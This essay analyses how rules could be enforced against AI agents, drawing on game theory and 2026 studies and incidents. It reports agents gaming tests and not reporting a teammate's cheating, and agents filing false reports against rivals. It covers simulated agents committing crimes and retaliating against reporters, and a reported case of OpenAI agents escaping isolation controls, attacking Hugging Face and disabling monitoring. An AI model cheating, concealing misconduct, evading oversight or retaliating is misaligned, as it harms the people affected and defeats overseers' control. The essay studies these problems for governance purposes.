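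The auditor made no reliable difference here. Agents mentioned their teammate's cheating in 31.0% of reports when there was an auditor and in 29.0% when there wasn't. The model mattered far more. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 agents mentioned the cheating in 108 of 120 reports, while agents from the other five models did so in 18 of 300.

GPT-5.6 Sol agents never read the teammate's message. They submitted their work as soon as their tests passed, so they didn't know there was anything to report. Ignorance is the fifth reason for not reporting, though Oliver would add that not looking can itself be a way of shirking. Ignorance doesn't explain the silence of most of the other models' agents, since between 85% and 98% of them read the chat after the teammate had posted. Reporting took little effort and carried no danger, so those that read the message and didn't report it must either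 have seen no duty to report or not wanted to.

They may have kept quiet partly because most of them had cheated too, and reporting the teammate would have invited questions about their own work. The Claude agents never cheated, so they didn't face this risk. Few agents in this experiment were what Heckathorn calls hypocrites, who enforce a rule they break themselves. But with only seven models, it is hard to tell whether honest agents report because they are honest or whether the same training produced both habits.

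Some agents also inferred what the team allowed from what the teammate did. DeepSeek agents cheated 78% of the time when the teammate was silent, 98% when it said it had cheated, and 45% when it said it had left the faulty test failing and explained why. One DeepSeek agent told its user that it was "Following the team's established practice". An agent that believes the team allows cheating sees no violation to report. Two Claude Opus agents did treat the cheating as a violation and urged the teammate to tell its own user about it.

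### Giving one agent the job

Ozer and colleagues gave no agent the job of checking the others, and they told each one to work alone. An agent assigned to report misconduct would have a weaker excuse for ignoring it as "not my task." The diffusion of responsibility that Darley and Latané described among human bystanders may also affect AI agents when every member of a team could speak up and none has to. If so, making one agent responsible for reporting misconduct should help.

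An agent whose title made it responsible for checking on others would have just as much work to do as any other agent that checked. The title would only settle whose job it was, so it would do more to clear up confusion about who should act than to prevent free riding. Some Japanese villages solved the same problem by making every eligible man take a turn as a detective, although they also had to deal with men who didn't want to serve. Language models learn in training to carry out the role their instructions give them, so a title may affect them more than it would affect a reluctant villager.

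The Hugging Face agents sometimes took assigned responsibilities seriously. In one case METR describes, an agent was in charge of a shared file. When the file disappeared and that agent didn't respond, a teammate with a spare copy hesitated to replace it, because only the agent in charge was supposed to do so. The teammate announced a countdown and, when nobody objected, put its copy in place. The agent in charge later thanked it. The same deference could delay reports of rule-breaking if the agent responsible for reporting fell silent, since the others might wait for it.

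Appointing an agent to report misconduct is less certain to work when the agents want to break the rule. The Hugging Face agents hoped that the attack would help them, and an agent chosen from among them would probably have shared that hope. They gave one another jobs such as coordinating, recruiting volunteers and running shared projects, but METR's investigators describe none whose job was to keep the others within the rules.

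## Whether distributed enforcement against powerful AI agents would stall

The Hugging Face agents did not police one another, so stopping them was left to outsiders. Powerful agents will often face this kind of distributed enforcement, in which platforms, firms, governments and rival agents each decide separately whether to act.

The argument that distributed enforcement would stall applies the second-order free-rider problem to powerful AI agents. Acting against such an agent takes money and expertise, and the agent may retaliate. Success would protect everyone the agent would have harmed, whether or not they helped, so each party would wait for another to act.

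Suppose an AI agent overcharges each of 1,000 firms by $1. Any one firm could spend $50 to investigate the agent and get it shut out, but it would also face a one-in-ten chance of a retaliatory attack costing it $500, which brings the expected cost to $100. Stopping the agent would save the firms $1,000 in total, but the firm that acted would save only $1, so no firm would act.

The argument is sound for these firms. It fails if one party has more than 100 of its own at stake, if penalizing the agent would cost somebody much less than 100, or if enforcing the rule is somebody's job.

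### The injured, the counterparty and the bystander

A party that an agent has already harmed has the least reason to wait for others to act. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company removed the intruding agents from its systems, fixed the flaws that had let them in, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. The intrusion threatened the company's own data, and no other company could have secured its systems for it.

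But shutting an intruder out is mostly self-defense. The agents lost their access, but that would not have deterred them from trying somewhere else. Hugging Face helped others by alerting the police and publishing an account within days, but on July 16 it still didn't know which model had attacked it. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its own AI was responsible. A victim's self-interest is therefore enough to get an attack stopped, but the attacker may still go unpunished.

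Anyone who does business with a powerful AI agent can punish it by refusing to deal, and may save money by doing so, like the members who withheld help in Panchanathan and Boyd's model. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend that organizations whose agents deal with strangers online decide in advance when those agents should withdraw.

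Refusing to deal with an agent costs a firm little only if the firm has a good alternative. If a firm gains 20 a month from dealing with an agent and could gain 18 from its nearest competitor, refusing costs 2. If the competitor offers only 5, refusing costs 15, and the firm may overlook a lot of harm to other people. The gap between an agent and its nearest competitor is likely to be wider when the agent is more capable.

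A bystander has no loss of its own to prevent by punishing a rule-breaker, and no deal with it to refuse. The state governments were nearly bystanders in July, since the agents had attacked a company, but a coalition of state attorneys general still demanded information from OpenAI in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. A joint demand takes little effort from each state and leaves none of them very exposed.

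California went further and sued OpenAI on November 16. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. California is asking the court to end the alleged practices and to make the two defendants give up any profits from them and each pay $2,500 per violation.

California's attorney general has a salaried staff, the power to issue subpoenas and voters who may approve of the suit. Like the guards in Castellón, he has the job of punishing rule-breakers, so the suit can make sense even if the state doesn't recover its costs. One suit may also be enough, because a court order that changed how OpenAI tests its models would protect people in other states too.

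It is less clear whether a meaningful penalty will follow. California sued four months after the attack, and the court has yet to decide the case. In *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Smalley (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation and answering subpoenas largely with public information and redacted documents. OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

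The complaint says OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If a court counted one violation by each of the two defendants for each of 80 incidents, the civil penalties would total 400,000 dollars, which OpenAI would hardly notice. The court could count many more violations, for example one for each misleading statement. The court orders and the surrender of profits would matter more than the penalties.

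### Agents that report their rivals

AI agents can act in seconds, but court cases take months. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested whether agents could help enforce rules by reporting one another. They simulated marketing agents competing for votes on their posts, chatbots competing for users, and fishing agents sharing a lake. Each setting had rules, such as a ban on deceptive product claims. Any agent could report another, and the platform could remove an agent, which ended its earnings.

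Half the agents were meant to follow the rules. To produce the bad agents in the other half, Ye and Steinhardt trained some on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings, and instructed others to win at all costs. Some of the instructed agents also received hints or outright orders to misuse the reports.

At first the platform removed every agent that anyone reported. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the specially trained bad agents filed false reports against their competitors, although nobody had taught them to, so the platform removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones.

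In the fishing setting, the same kind of agent mostly told the truth. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to the fact that an agent that overfishes takes fish from all the others, so even a badly behaved agent gains by reporting it. A marketing agent, by contrast, gains when any competitor is removed, guilty or innocent. Rivalry gives agents a private reason to report, but the accuracy of their reports depends on what they are competing for. When Ye and Steinhardt told fishing agents to win at all costs, false reports eliminated most of the population within three rounds.

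Reports were also sparse, so many violations may have gone unreported. Under the simplest rule, filing a report carried no penalty and could remove a competitor, so agents weren't keeping quiet to avoid a penalty. Ye and Steinhardt suggest paying small bonuses for accurate reports, or requiring each agent to review another occasionally to stay on the platform.

To deal with false reports, Ye and Steinhardt gave each agent a reliability score:

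$$\text{reliability} = \frac{2+v}{3+v+p}.$$

Here $v$ is the number of an agent's reports that a checking program has confirmed, and $p$ is a penalty for those it has rejected. A new agent starts with a score of two-thirds. The platform checks an accusation only when its accusers' scores add up to at least two-thirds, so it eventually ignores an agent that keeps lying.

In the simple version, each false report adds 1 to $p$, so an agent can keep its score from falling below two-thirds by filing two accurate reports for every false one. In the escalating version, the first false report adds 3, the second 6 and the third 9. The agent then needs six accurate reports to make up for one false report, 18 for two and 36 for three. Out of 300 reports, it could file 100 false ones under the simple version but only nine under the escalating version.

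The table shows how well each rule removed rule-breakers while sparing other agents, when the rule-breakers were the specially trained ones. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random.

| What the platform does | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes every reported agent | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Checks each report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Checks, and removes false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
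| Uses simple reliability scores | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Uses escalating reliability scores | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Removing false reporters did worse than chance among the chatbots because good agents sometimes made mistakes and were removed for them. An agent that makes an honest mistake needs a lighter penalty than one that keeps lying, much like first offenders in Castellón. Escalating scores came first or second in 11 of 12 cases across the three settings and four kinds of bad agent, though no rule was best everywhere.

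Real platforms would be harder to police than the one in the experiment. The checking program was a small language model, which a clever agent might fool, and the calculations about patient liars assume that each liar works alone. More importantly, the experiment's platform could remove any agent, and a removed agent could not return under another name. The experiment therefore tests whether agents will supply good evidence, but not whether anyone would use it against an agent strong enough to resist.

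### Punishing crimes or blocking them

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, studied how agents behave after a penalty. They rebuilt Emergence World, a simulated town whose AI inhabitants work, vote and sometimes commit crimes. Their version had ten agents running on the same Grok model, each with its own character profile. The agents could punch or intimidate one another, steal, and burn down buildings. The researchers chose Grok because the town of Grok agents had been the most violent in the original project.

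The town simulation ran 79 times, for two or three simulated days each time. In some runs, agents could report crimes, and an offender was sanctioned if witnesses or a signed record of every action proved the report. In others, software checked each action in advance and blocked any attempt to use one of the four crime tools. Each row of the table gives totals for five runs.

| Where agents could report, and what happened | Crimes | Reports | Proven reports | Crimes against reporters |
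|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police station, no sanctions | 191 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Police station, sanctions, witnesses | 267 | 43 | 17 | 28 |
| Police station, sanctions, signed record | 260 | 11 | 11 | 33 |
| Anywhere, sanctions, witnesses | 154 | 50 | 21 | 15 |
| Anywhere, sanctions, signed record | 118 | 39 | 36 | 17 |
| Crime tools blocked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The runs with reporting from anywhere lasted two days and the others three, so their crime totals are not directly comparable.)

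When agents had to walk to the police station, they reported 16% of crimes with witnesses and 4% with the record. When they could report from anywhere, they reported about a third in both cases. A small inconvenience evidently discouraged many reports, as the second-order problem would lead us to expect. But the walk was only part of the reason agents didn't report crimes, since most still went unreported without it.

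Crime also stayed profitable because agents reported too little of it. An offender gained 80 points of influence by intimidating someone and lost 210 if a report was proven. Even if every report had been proven, agents would have had to report more than 38% of intimidations to make them unprofitable, and they reported about 33% of crimes. Witnesses could prove just under half of the reported intimidations, which raised the required reporting rate to 78%.

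Higher fines might not have stopped the main offender, an agent called Anchor. Its profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and it treated being reported as more conflict. In the runs that allowed reporting from anywhere, Anchor committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour.

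Offenders also attacked agents that had reported them, which Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe as retribution. Some of these attacks probably were revenge, but Anchor attacked other agents constantly, so it is hard to tell how many. Either way, reporting Anchor did not protect an agent from it.

The other nine agents may have responded to the threat of sanctions. When they could report from anywhere, they committed 28 crimes with witnesses and 11 with the signed record. The instructions for the signed record also said that a reported crime was always proven, so that statement may have mattered as much as the record itself. Sanctions failed on Anchor, but Anchor had instructions to seek out trouble, so its case doesn't show that sanctions never work on AI agents.

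Blocking crimes in advance worked in every run, but someone has to operate the block. In the last of the four studies, the agents belonged to three organizations, one of which ran the town. There were no crimes when that organization was honest, but its own agents committed 71 when it cheated. It upheld none of the 42 complaints about them and all 55 of its own false accusations.

Under the alternative, an agent could act only if every organization except its own approved, and the same cheating led to no crimes and no false convictions.

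Under this arrangement, Ann, Ben and Carol must approve Dan's action before he takes it, so doing nothing stops him instead of letting him get away with a violation. Nobody has to volunteer to punish him afterward, but somebody still has to pay for the checks in advance, as with a punishment fund. The drawback is that any one organization can hold up legitimate business.

Agents kept complaining even when it achieved nothing. Under the cheating host, agents from the other two organizations filed three complaints on the first day and 24 on the second. A person weighing the effort against the results would probably have given up. But none of these agents proposed removing one of the cheating organization's agents, although the rules allowed it.

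Blocking could hardly have failed in this experiment, because the software blocked the crime tools and the agents had no way to attack it. In July, however, OpenAI's agents got past the controls meant to isolate them. The software also blocked only four of the 39 tools and could not detect lies in permitted messages. In one run that allowed a limited number of each crime, the agents used up their intimidations and then began punching.

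Two of the three researchers designed CoordX, the protocol behind the shared record, and all three designed its system of rules. They registered their plans in advance, reported every run and published their data, so they are unlikely to have hidden unfavorable results. They could still have chosen a test that suited their product, though Anchor's profile came from the original town. Other teams should repeat the comparison with different models, several kinds of offender and agents that can attack the record.

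### Proposals for holding agents to account

The writer David Brin has proposed that AIs hold one another accountable, as competing companies and political parties do. This directly addresses the second-order problem, since a rival that gains from exposing an offender doesn't need public spirit to do it. Ye and Steinhardt's results support the idea where a violation hurts the rival itself. Where rivals gain from any accusation, true or false, Brin's system would need a trusted judge or a way for the parties to check the evidence themselves.

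*Institutional AI* (2026) proposes setting sanctions so that obeying the rules is each agent's best choice, whatever its internal preferences. A sanction changes an agent's best choice only if it takes away something the agent values, which makes Anchor a difficult case because it apparently valued conflict more than influence. The proposal works better if the sanction also removes the agent's ability to act.

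*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a 2026 position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, recommends that researchers test groups of agents together with the institutions that govern them, because agents that behave well individually can still do harm collectively. It lists costly enforcement and cascades of punishment among the dangers, and calls for proportional, reversible penalties rather than more punishment. This fits the experiments with people, in which unrestricted punishment often led to feuds.

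Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, offers seven principles, including accountable authority and opportunities for criticism and correction. He also proposes running matched groups of agents under different institutions, which would help separate the effect of the institution from that of the model. Hyland-Wood and colleagues could not separate the two because they used a single model.

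Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, suggest that a platform reduce an offending agent's standing in stages, first keeping it away from valuable dealings, then excluding it for a time, and finally banning it. Punishers don't each have to pay a fee under this scheme, and an excluded agent can do less harm even if it doesn't care about losing points.

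But an agent can have as many names as its operator likes. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer could slightly change a banned model and present it as new. If Dan could lose his good standing and return the next day as Dave with a clean record, his only penalty would be the trouble of changing his name. A group can protect itself by giving newcomers no standing until they earn it, but this also disadvantages honest newcomers.

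Copies can also vouch for one another. Reid and colleagues report that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them, or about one for every 88 agents. A reputation score that counts favorable reviews is unreliable if one person's agents can write 88 of them.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering each agent as a legal object tied to an identified person or company, with a way to revoke its authority. Penalties would then fall on an owner who, unlike an agent, can't be copied, and a renamed agent would still lead back to the same owner. California could sue OpenAI because the company had acknowledged that the agents were its own. If the operator had been anonymous, the state would not have known whom to sue.

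Building a register raises the second-order problem again. Reid and colleagues say that the technical standards for identifying agents mostly exist, but that no widely trusted organization issues the identities. Everybody would benefit from such an organization, but no single company has the funding or authority to create one. Operators who expect to break the rules would stay off a voluntary register, so others would have to refuse to deal with unregistered agents.

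### What AI changes

AI greatly reduces the work that some enforcement takes. Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion and to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. As in the volunteer's dilemma, the less effort it takes to act, the less likely it is that everyone holds back.

Some of these reductions in effort may not last. Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it had to use a model it could run on its own computers. Easier monitoring is also of little use if agents can switch it off. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state's complaint cites OpenAI's discovery that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

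AI could also make promises easier to keep, because software can carry out a conditional pledge automatically. Firms that agree to exclude an agent once enough others have signed could not then back out. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a comparison in which contracts and mediation led to far more cooperation between AI agents than repeated dealings or reputation did, and a simulated market of 18 agents in which a mediator that guaranteed both sides of a trade did better than costly sanctions. A powerful agent may refuse to sign such a contract, but the enforcers can still use one among themselves.

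Capable agents can also retaliate more effectively than a fisher with one boat, because they can run many copies at once and attack an enforcer's computers from anywhere. Ye and Steinhardt saw bad agents occasionally threaten competitors or recruit others to report them. If an offender can tell which enforcer acted first, that enforcer bears most of the risk, and the others have a stronger reason to let it act alone.

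Adding AI enforcers helps less if they share faults. Suppose each of three programs misses 30% of violations. All three will miss the same violation only 2.7% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 30% of the time if they are copies of one model and make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues warn that nobody on the open internet can check how many agents depend on the same model, so an organization may mistake three copies of one model for three independent inspectors.

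Enforcers may also collude with the agents they are supposed to watch. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents could take turns breaking a rule and reporting one another to collect rewards, and could learn to punish members who report in earnest. This would be a modern version of Macdaniel's gang, except that the accomplices may be copies of one another. Using models from different developers should make both shared mistakes and collusion less likely, though it won't prevent either.

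### Where a stall is likely

The 1,000 firms would act if the harm were less evenly spread. If one of them lost 150, it would gain by paying the expected 100 to stop the agent, and the other 999 would benefit without paying. If three firms lost 150 each, they would face a volunteer's dilemma, and Diekmann's formula gives a 54% chance that none of them would act. Real groups often do better than the formula predicts, but one clear victim is still more likely to act than three that can't coordinate.

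A stronger agent could deter even the single victim from acting. If its revenge would cost the firm 5,000 instead of 500, with the same one-in-ten chance, acting would cost 550 on average, and the firm would be better off accepting the loss of 150. Hugging Face did not have to make this choice, because leaving the agents inside its systems was more dangerous than removing them. A company that depends on an agent for its daily business, or whose secrets the agent already holds, might well decide not to act.

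Enforcement is also likely to stall when it works only if everyone takes part. Suppose ten companies rent out computers and an agent needs only one of them to keep running. If nine refuse to serve it, they lose its business without stopping it, and the tenth gains a customer. Each company should therefore refuse only if it expects all the others to refuse, which is a stricter condition than the fishers' quorum of six out of ten. Penalizing a company that keeps serving the agent would help, but somebody would again have to be willing to do it.

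When firms wait for one another to enforce a rule, a government can break the stall by using taxes to pay people to enforce it. But a government's powers usually stop at its borders, so governments may also wait for one another. The country or state where an agent's operator is based has a further reason to be lenient, because it collects the operator's taxes but bears only part of the harm. This doesn't always prevent enforcement. California sued OpenAI even though the company has its headquarters in San Francisco.
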